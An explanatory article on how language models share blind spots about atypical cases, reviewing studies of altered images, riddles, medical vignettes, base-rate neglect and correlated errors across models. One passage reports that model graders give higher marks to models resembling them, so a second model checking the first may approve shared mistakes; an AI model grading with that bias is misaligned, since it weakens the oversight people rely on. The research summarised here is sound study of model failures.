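# Shared Blind Spots of Language Models About Atypical Cases

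## What is a shared blind spot about atypical cases?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. People now use these models to help judge job applicants, companies, patients and scientific papers. An atypical case is one whose true outcome or merit differs from what its visible category suggests, such as a school dropout who would make an excellent engineer. A blind spot is a repeated failure to use evidence that is present and would change the judgment. A blind spot is shared when several models have it on the same cases.

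### The broken leg

The problem is older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or simple formulas better predict what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the book's best-known example, in which a statistical table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%.

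Meehl drew a narrower lesson from the story than people who quote it to defend expert judgment. He accepted that an expert may notice something unusual that the formula leaves out, but insisted on counting how often guesses based on such details are right. For decades, the counts have gone against the experts. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, published by Grove and colleagues in 2000, in which mechanical rules did clearly better in 46% of comparisons, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%.

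Recht thinks the contest is close to rigged. A formula gives one prediction to everyone with the same recorded data, and the best such prediction is whatever has most often been right for that group. If the future resembles the past and the judges look only at averages, the formula wins almost by definition. Catching a real broken leg adds little to an expert's average, as we can see with some invented numbers. Suppose the professor breaks his leg on one Friday in 500, and an expert who notices gains one correct forecast. The same expert also overrules the formula on five other Fridays because of a cough or a bad mood, neither of which keeps the professor at home. The formula would be right on 90% of such Fridays and the expert is right on 10%, so he loses four correct forecasts on average and ends up three behind the formula.

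Real overrides look much like this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant and could overrule the recommendation. The score was based on factors such as prior arrests and age at first arrest, and no language model was involved. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The 2023 study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency would not be mistaken for poor prediction. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had flipped a coin.

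The weaker judges saw exceptions where there were none. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this evidence suggestive because the sample includes only 62 judges, of whom about six beat the algorithm.

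Hiring managers did no better in a study of 15 firms that had introduced a job test, which also did not involve language models. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who more often hired against the test's ranking ended up with worse hires on average. When firms later hired top scorers whom managers had passed over, these people stayed about 8% longer than the middle scorers chosen ahead of them, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. But in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days, length of stay is weak evidence of whether a manager had spotted someone exceptional. Both studies also counted overrides of every kind, not just those involving atypical cases.

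Meehl's example differs from the case of language models in one respect. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting research, points out that a broken-leg cue must by definition lie outside the formula, since correcting for something the formula already includes counts it twice. Meehl's table did not include the broken leg. A language model, by contrast, can take in a whole medical record or job application, which may well include the unusual fact. If the input includes that fact and the model still answers 90%, a missing variable can't explain the answer.

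### Ignored, missing and rejected evidence

Suppose a shipping company wants a data analyst, and a model turns down a former ship's cook, a former jockey and a former stage magician.

The cook writes in a single line of her application that she built the forecasting system her last employer uses to stock its whole fleet. That line is salient, meaning that a knowledgeable person looking at the same evidence would notice it at once, and it should have changed the decision. The jockey would have been superb at the job, but nobody could have learned that from his application. The magician lists an international data science award that anyone can buy for a fee, and the model's answer correctly includes this fact.

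The three rejections look identical in the company's records. Only the cook's points to a blind spot, and only if the model keeps failing on evidence like hers, since any judge makes occasional mistakes. The jockey's success could not have been predicted. The model weighed the magician's unusual evidence and rightly rejected it, and that judgment would still be sound even if he later did well by luck.

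Outcomes alone can't distinguish these people, because the cook and the jockey would both have excelled, so one has to check what was in the file. A fact that stands out in the file may still be uninformative. The violent case was highly salient to the weaker bail judges, but it was useless for judging the next defendant. A critic who counts every unusual success as a blind spot is therefore expecting models to predict some successes that nothing in the file indicated. A model that accepted every odd application would repeat the judges' mistake.

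### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have unusual backgrounds, and ten of those 50 would excel. A screening rule that rejects all 50 is 80% accurate on this group because it is right about 40 of them, but it rejects all ten who would excel.

Two other measures bring the failure out. Precision is the share of picks that prove right. Recall is the share of all the right cases that were picked. Here is the same rule beside two others, applied to the same 50 people:

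| Rule | Excellent people found | Wrong picks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all 50 | 0 | 0 | 80% | no picks | 0% |
| Pick 20, of whom 7 would excel | 7 | 13 | 68% | 35% | 70% |
| Accept all 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Anyone who chooses by accuracy will choose the rule that finds nobody. Accuracy counts a wasted interview and a missed excellent candidate as one error each, but few employers would weigh them equally. The middle rule finds seven excellent people but makes 13 wrong picks, so it is better for any employer who thinks an excellent hire is worth two wasted interviews.

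The other 950 applicants make the problem even harder to see. Suppose the rule picks 100 of them, 80 of whom would excel, and rejects 20 others who would also excel. It is then right about 910 of the 950, and the 40 correct rejections among the unusual applicants bring its overall accuracy to 95%. A rule that did equally well on the 950 and also found every unusual applicant who would excel, instead of none, would score 96%. A buyer comparing two products could easily mistake that one-point difference for noise.

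These figures do not yet establish a blind spot, because the rule has one only to the extent that the ten can be distinguished from the other 40 using the files. If the ten look exactly like the others on paper, no reader of the files could do better than guess.

### How a language model arrives at a judgment

Developers first train a network on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Given the first half of a recruiter's report, it will write a plausible second half.

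Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate good responses to instructions. They then show it pairs of its own answers and tell it which one people preferred, though a smaller network trained to predict human preferences often makes that choice instead. Another method rewards the model when a program confirms that it completed a task correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and writing code as the typical uses. For hiring decisions, however, no program can confirm during training that an applicant would have excelled.

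The recruiter supplies the prompt, which might contain instructions, the job description and a résumé. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many models generate reasoning in the same way before giving a verdict. Token selection is usually partly random, so the same résumé can score 6 out of 10 in one run and 7 in the next.

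That score is the text that training has made likely after such a prompt. It is not based on a table of past applicants and their careers, unlike the forecast for Professor Glotz, which did come from such a table. The model has a blind spot if, for the ship's cook and people like her, the line about the forecasting system reliably fails to shift those probabilities enough to matter.

### When many judges repeat one miss

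If a single recruiter skips that line, the cook misses out on one job and can apply elsewhere. Applying elsewhere helps her less if the next reader skips the line too.

Suppose ten employers each overlook eight of the same ten excellent but unusual applicants. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten employers overlook a given applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so about one of the ten applicants gets no offer. If all ten employers instead use one model that misses the same eight people, eight get no offer. The joint miss rate is the share of relevant cases that every judge in a group gets wrong. It is about 11% in the first situation and 80% in the second. Each employer's accuracy, precision and recall can be the same in both situations, so no employer could discover the difference by auditing its own hiring.

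Researchers call errors correlated when two or more models err on the same cases more often than a stated baseline predicts. The baseline above is a group of fully independent judges, but choosing a fair baseline (the null model) is harder than this arithmetic suggests. Shared blind spots are only one kind of correlated error. If ten models all reject the jockey, their errors are correlated, but they don't share a blind spot because his file contained nothing for them to overlook.

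Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover similar systems, including those that only share components such as training data. The wider sense is the useful one for language models.

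Systemic exclusion is the rejection of one person by every, or nearly every, decision-maker. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) call it systemic rejection in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of older screening software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models that rank résumés. Systemic exclusion differs from monoculture, which describes the tools rather than what happens to a person, and either can occur without the other. For example, hiring managers who shared a prejudice could exclude the same people long before anyone automated hiring. Systemic exclusion is also not always an error. The 2022 paper mentions would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

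In a polyculture, the opposite of a monoculture, decision-makers rely on different algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) set out the intuitive case for polyculture, which is that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm may do well with the next firm's. They doubt, however, that monoculture leaves more people without jobs overall. The intuitive case depends on the algorithms missing different things. Ten employers who buy models from ten companies have a polyculture by number of suppliers, but if all ten models miss the line about the forecasting system, the cook is no better off than if every employer used the same model.

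## Do language models overlook atypical cases?

Models can share a blind spot only if each of them has it, so this section begins with tests of individual models. Researchers usually take something familiar, change the one detail that decides the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too. Models have failed many of these tests, and how badly they fail depends mostly on how recent they are and whether the detail is in text or in a picture.

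### Improbable and impossible events

The simplest test uses base models, which have had no post-training. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that 35 base models assign to sentences differing in a single word. In one set, the sentences begin "the cure for the disease was discovered by the" and end with different nouns. "Doctor" makes a typical event, "guest" makes an odd but possible one, and "medication" and "stamp" make impossible ones, since neither can discover anything. A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English or 57 in Mandarin.

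The models usually ranked "doctor" above "stamp". They did worse when the possible event was unusual, and worst when the impossible word fit the topic but the possible word didn't, as when they had to rank "guest" above "medication". Every model tested scored at or below chance on these pairs, in both languages.

The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of ten base models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 20 points during training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose as training went on, but scores on "guest" against "medication" never rose above chance, and the larger models, if anything, got worse.

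The study shows that a base model can favor an impossible event that fits the topic over a possible one that fits less well, but it does not show that an assistant would reject the ship's cook. The researchers chose the hardest pairs specifically to mislead models, and they tested only one kind of impossibility. A base model also predicts what people write, and people writing about cures mention medication far more often than guests. Post-training and step-by-step reasoning might correct the tendency, but the study did not test either.

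### Altered pictures

The failures are clearest in tests with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known things, for example by giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five leading vision-language models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count the legs or stripes.

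All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and on animals with an extra leg it was 2%. About 76% of all their answers were what someone would say if they knew the subject but had not looked at the picture.

Weak image processing does not explain this well. The image-processing parts of such models held enough information to give the right number of legs 95% of the time. Removing the background, which made the subject less recognisable, raised average accuracy by 21 points. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. However, some of the tasks were also hard for people, whose scores under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%.

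In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test on newer models. They built 554 pairs of normal and altered images, mostly with small counts, and had people check that the altered part was plainly visible. Human accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.9% on the normal images to 97.5% on the altered ones, although these figures come from majority votes of 25 people, which remove individual mistakes. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on normal images, at 96.9%, but dropped to 47.5% on altered ones.

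On altered images, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number, whereas poor counting alone would have produced more scattered errors. The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when something had been added.

The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% does not necessarily show a year's progress. *CounterCount* also ran most of its tests with reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four models from the Qwen and Gemma families raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy by 4.3 points.

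These failures are clear blind spots because the models repeatedly answer as if the altered part were not there, even though it is in plain view.

### Altered puzzles

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so there is nothing to explain because three days after Friday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each.

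The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering with a trick that the question no longer needed.

Memorisation seems to be a large part of the problem. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, giving the plain answer to most of the altered riddles. Each of the other eight models gave a trick answer to more than a third of them.

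None of the nine models used its reasoning mode, and the instructions asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. People often use models this way for quick questions, but a careful user would not set one up like this to judge patients or job applicants.

The riddles also suggest that models don't always fall back on the ordinary explanation. Here the ordinary explanation was correct, but the models fell back on the familiar text and gave an exotic one. A cowboy who leaves on Monday is ordinary in life but unusual in riddles about cowboys, and the models answered as though this riddle were like the others. So whether a case is atypical depends on which category the model is likely to put it in.

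### Birds that do not fly

"Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. Philosophers call such sentences generics, and reasoning well with them means applying the rule by default but dropping it for exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind of reasoning. In one pattern, the model is told that birds fly, that penguins are birds that don't fly, and that Tweety is a penguin, and it should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

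Several of the leading models did well on many of the patterns, so they could handle the basic idea that a specific fact overrides a general rule. But most of the 28 models either treated generics as if they held without exception or failed to separate reasonable conclusions from those that must be true. Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Models that had scored above 75% without it dropped 11 points on average, though the effect varied widely.

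Another pattern is more relevant to people who don't fit a category. Dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. By the experts' standard, Fido is presumably still hairy, because being unusual in one way is no reason to think he is unusual in another. By the same reasoning, an applicant's odd career is no reason to assume that everything else about her is odd. It would be unfair to hold only models to this standard, since Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people in earlier experiments often resisted such conclusions too.

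Models can also give an exception too much weight. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), researchers told models that penguins do not fly and then asked whether "Birds fly" is accurate. Agreement dropped considerably, even though penguins don't make the statement false. For some models, it dropped even when the examples were chosen at random. The models in that experiment, such as Llama 2, are now very old, and the 28 models in the later study included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so neither result is much evidence about a model released in 2026.

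### Patients who do not fit the textbook

Strong models now score too high on medical exams for the scores to distinguish them. GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). Vals AI, which tests language models, has dropped MedQA from its rankings because almost every recent model scores above 95%.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions written to defeat routine answers. One question describes a patient on blood thinners, which in exam questions often lead to bleeding in the brain. This patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible. About half of the questions also include the option to seek more information before acting.

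The four best models scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. On a question about measuring the blood pressure of a patient with amputated limbs, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong answer from run to run, so a consistent answer was weak evidence that it was correct.

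The authors kept only questions that they thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer, yet on each of 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. On those 20, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on eight. Some of the gap between models and physicians may therefore reflect disputable questions, and the physicians' average is rough because there were only five of them. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier.

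A larger study, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested the leading models of 2025 on 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The first story in each pair is an ordinary case. To make the second, the researchers replaced the findings that pointed to the correct disease with findings that pointed to a close rival, and left the rest unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96%.

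The table shows how often three models diagnosed the original cases correctly, and how they responded to altered versions of the cases they got right. The last two columns are derived from the figures Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Original case correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Found the new diagnosis | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
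| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

These are poor results for models that easily pass medical exams, but not all of them measure whether a model ignores evidence. The researchers deliberately picked original cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. If a model can't tell the two diseases apart and always names the one that is correct in the original, it will get the altered case wrong and be counted as ignoring the new evidence, when it actually lacked medical knowledge.

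Two details suggest that a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 had completely ignored the decisive symptom in over 35% of its errors. They also kept a pair of cases only if at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 agreed that the altered story pointed to the new disease. So models that could often confirm the right diagnosis when someone suggested it still failed to find it on their own. But confirming a diagnosis is easier than finding one, and models may agree too readily.

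Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more susceptible because they have learned the usual patterns better. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than several weaker models, but it also got both versions right more often than any other model tested on its own. The researchers found no meaningful relation between a model's size and its resistance to the altered evidence.

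### Too much weight on a vivid detail

All these tests measure whether a model gives an unusual fact enough weight, but a model can also give one too much. People often focus on a striking detail and forget the base rate, which is how common something is to begin with.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 applicants would make outstanding analysts. Eight of those ten taught themselves to program as children, but so did 99 of the other 990. Of the 107 applicants with this detail on their résumés, eight would be outstanding, so each has about a 7% chance of being one of them. A judge who neglects the base rate considers only that eight in ten outstanding analysts taught themselves to program, and puts the chance near 80%.

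Language models make this mistake too, or at least they did. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also reports that models, like people, do better when the problem uses counts, as in the example above, instead of percentages.

The best-known puzzle in this area describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who took part in protests as a student. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people choose the feminist bank teller, but that can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the puzzle in a set of questions for models and keeps Linda's usual description. A correct answer to this famous question proves little, since a model may have memorised it, as the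 nine models had memorised riddles.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Chadimová and colleagues disguised the words that trigger the stereotype in a Linda-like task. The models then made the error less often, so at least part of the error came from the vivid wording and not from an inability to follow the logic.

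The rest of the evidence is mixed. The same 2026 paper cites one study in which models sometimes used probabilities soundly and sometimes judged by stereotype, and another in which the inconsistencies between models' probabilities shrank as models grew larger. It also notes that few studies ask models for numerical probabilities. These results all date from 2024, so there is good evidence of base-rate neglect in older models, but it is uncertain how large the problem is in current ones.

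A model may ignore exceptions and overreact to vivid details for the same reason. Linda's description calls up a familiar figure, much as a picture of a bird calls up two legs, and in both cases the familiar association can override the fact that should decide the answer. If this explanation is right, the same model could reject the ship's cook because of her job title and hire the magician because of his impressive-sounding award.

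### What the newest models still miss

In the most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People, tested on one version of each question, scored about 91%.

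The researchers also measured consistency. They wrote four similar versions of every question and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The same five models did this for 86% of the question sets on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, for 92%.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which is the kind of repeated failure that a blind spot requires. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

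Even the repeated failures were narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set of four versions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Such a model has trouble with one particular picture of mugs rather than with counting mugs in general, so the failure is hard to predict from its other answers.

Most of these questions do not involve atypical cases. The relevant failures, in which a model gave the standard answer to an altered riddle or accepted a false premise, made up 8% of wrong answers and fewer than one in 100 of all answers from the 18 models. The questions were also harder than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed.

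Short written puzzles with one changed word therefore no longer reliably fool the best models, provided the models are allowed to reason. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The riddle results from earlier in 2026 were obtained with reasoning switched off, so they may reflect how models perform when run quickly and cheaply more than what models can do.

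Models still struggle with pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and reasoning did much less to prevent them. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same change in reasoning effort changed the score on visual questions by only about three points. However, many of these errors were ordinary miscounts or misread directions, so the 73% figure does not measure the share of atypical cases that models miss. *CounterCount* provides better evidence of that, since it found that models from 2026 still gave the usual number for plainly altered objects.

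The evidence on longer written cases, where the decisive fact sits among many ordinary ones, is older and more worrying. GPT-5 scored 96% on the standard exam but missed the new diagnosis in 71% of the altered cases whose originals it had diagnosed correctly. It is now several releases behind the best models, and its successors may well do better on altered cases, but high exam scores are no reason to assume so.

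## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even if models all judge atypical cases poorly, they may get different ones wrong. To test this, researchers give many models the same questions and compare their mistakes. Models from different companies share far more mistakes than independent judges would, but hardly any of the questions so far have involved atypical cases.

### The same wrong answer

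The largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042. For every pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option. They excluded the other questions because good models often agree simply by both being right.

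On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picking would give 33%, since each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random picking. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random picking would predict.

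Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay the same. The last row of the table is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely the models' scores spread.

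| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, high accuracy raised agreement between models about six times as much as coming from the same company did. By this estimate, the best models from two different companies would agree more than two average models from one company. The same paper's simulation of hiring suggests that this agreement can lead every employer to reject some of the same applicants.

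Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no public connection between them, but agreement that close suggests an undisclosed link rather than convergence. If there is a link, a buyer who assumes that each supplier provides a different judge would overestimate how many different judges there are.

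### Correcting for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity called CAPA ("chance adjusted probabilistic agreement"), which accounts for the fact that accurate models often agree even if they have nothing in common.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 70 right. They are both right on 58 questions and pick the same wrong option on six, so their observed agreement is 64%. On another 12 questions, they pick different wrong options. CAPA counts those 12 as disagreement, while an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement because it records only whether each answer was right.

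Two independent models that are each 70% accurate would be expected to agree on 52% of the questions. Both would be right on 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both would be wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). On a third of the questions they both got wrong, they would happen to pick the same one of the three wrong options, which adds 3% to the 49%.

CAPA is the excess over this figure, divided by the largest excess possible:

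(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25

The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less.

The full measure also uses the models' probabilities. If one model gives 51% to option A and 49% to option B, and another does the reverse, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate the expected agreement, CAPA uses each model's average probability on the correct option instead of its accuracy.

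Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

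The researchers also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's answers right 67% of the time. So if an employer uses a second model to check the first, it may approve mistakes that both models make.

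### Newer models

All of those models date from early 2025 or before. Later studies mostly report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models current in June 2026 on a mixture of standard questions. The average correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder set, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38.

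*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so mixing providers did not make errors more independent. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was only 0.07. Pairing the two would make the judgments more independent but add mistakes, because the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test. On a second test, the leading models were barely more accurate than the open-weight ones, and errors were about as correlated among the Gemini judges as among the open-weight judges.

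The most recent evidence is *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 255 puzzles that hobbyists had written for one another. GPT-6.1 solved 75% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66%. None of the nine models solved 17 of the puzzles. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one such puzzle would be expected, given how often each model failed. *Puzzling-Bench* also built a team of models by repeatedly adding whichever one solved the most puzzles the team had not yet solved. Opus 5.5, the second-best model, added only one solved puzzle, and most of the gain came from a model of the previous generation.

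### From pairs to the whole group

An applicant whom two models miss can still get a job through a third, so the joint miss rate matters most to her. Correlations between pairs of models do not determine that rate. In the example below, four excellent applicants apply in two markets, each with three models.

| Applicant | Models that miss her in the first market | Models that miss her in the second market |
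|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Bea | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Dora | none | 3 |

In both markets, every model misses two of the four applicants, and every pair of models has exactly one miss in common. An audit that compared models two at a time would find no difference between the markets. But every model in the second market misses Ana, while each applicant in the first gets through with at least one model.

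Chen proves the general point and finds a practical effect in a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2%. Because only 17 problems fell in this group, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar excess of shared errors. All nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). In about half of the shared errors, the models answered "contradiction", although that was the right label for only about a sixth of all items.

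Lowering the correlation between two models' errors may do little to reduce how often both accept the same false claim, because that also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similarly small difference among 15 open-weight models. For this comparison, they used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, to tell whether it treated a claim as true. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36 and accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, while pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 and did so 8.9%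 of the time. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family.

### Forecasts

Judging a company or an applicant is more like forecasting than like taking an exam. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so a forecast of 0.8 has an error of −0.2 if the event happened and +0.8 if it did not. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

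Spiro warns that the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, since the events were in the past. He flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. But this filter doesn't remove questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had seen.

The way Spiro calculated the errors is a bigger problem, because the same outcome goes into both models' errors. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the question and each draw a random number between 0 and 1. Whenever the event happens, both errors are negative, and whenever it doesn't, both are positive. If half of the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.75, even though the forecasters have nothing in common. (The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random draw adds 1/12, and 1/4 is three-quarters of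 the total.)

Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore much weaker evidence of a shared tendency than they seem. Spiro contrasts them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers calculated errors in the same way on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence.

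### The same few examples

A model can also overlook something by never mentioning it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 one-word requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Hundreds of trees would have been correct answers to that request, but 95% of the replies were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

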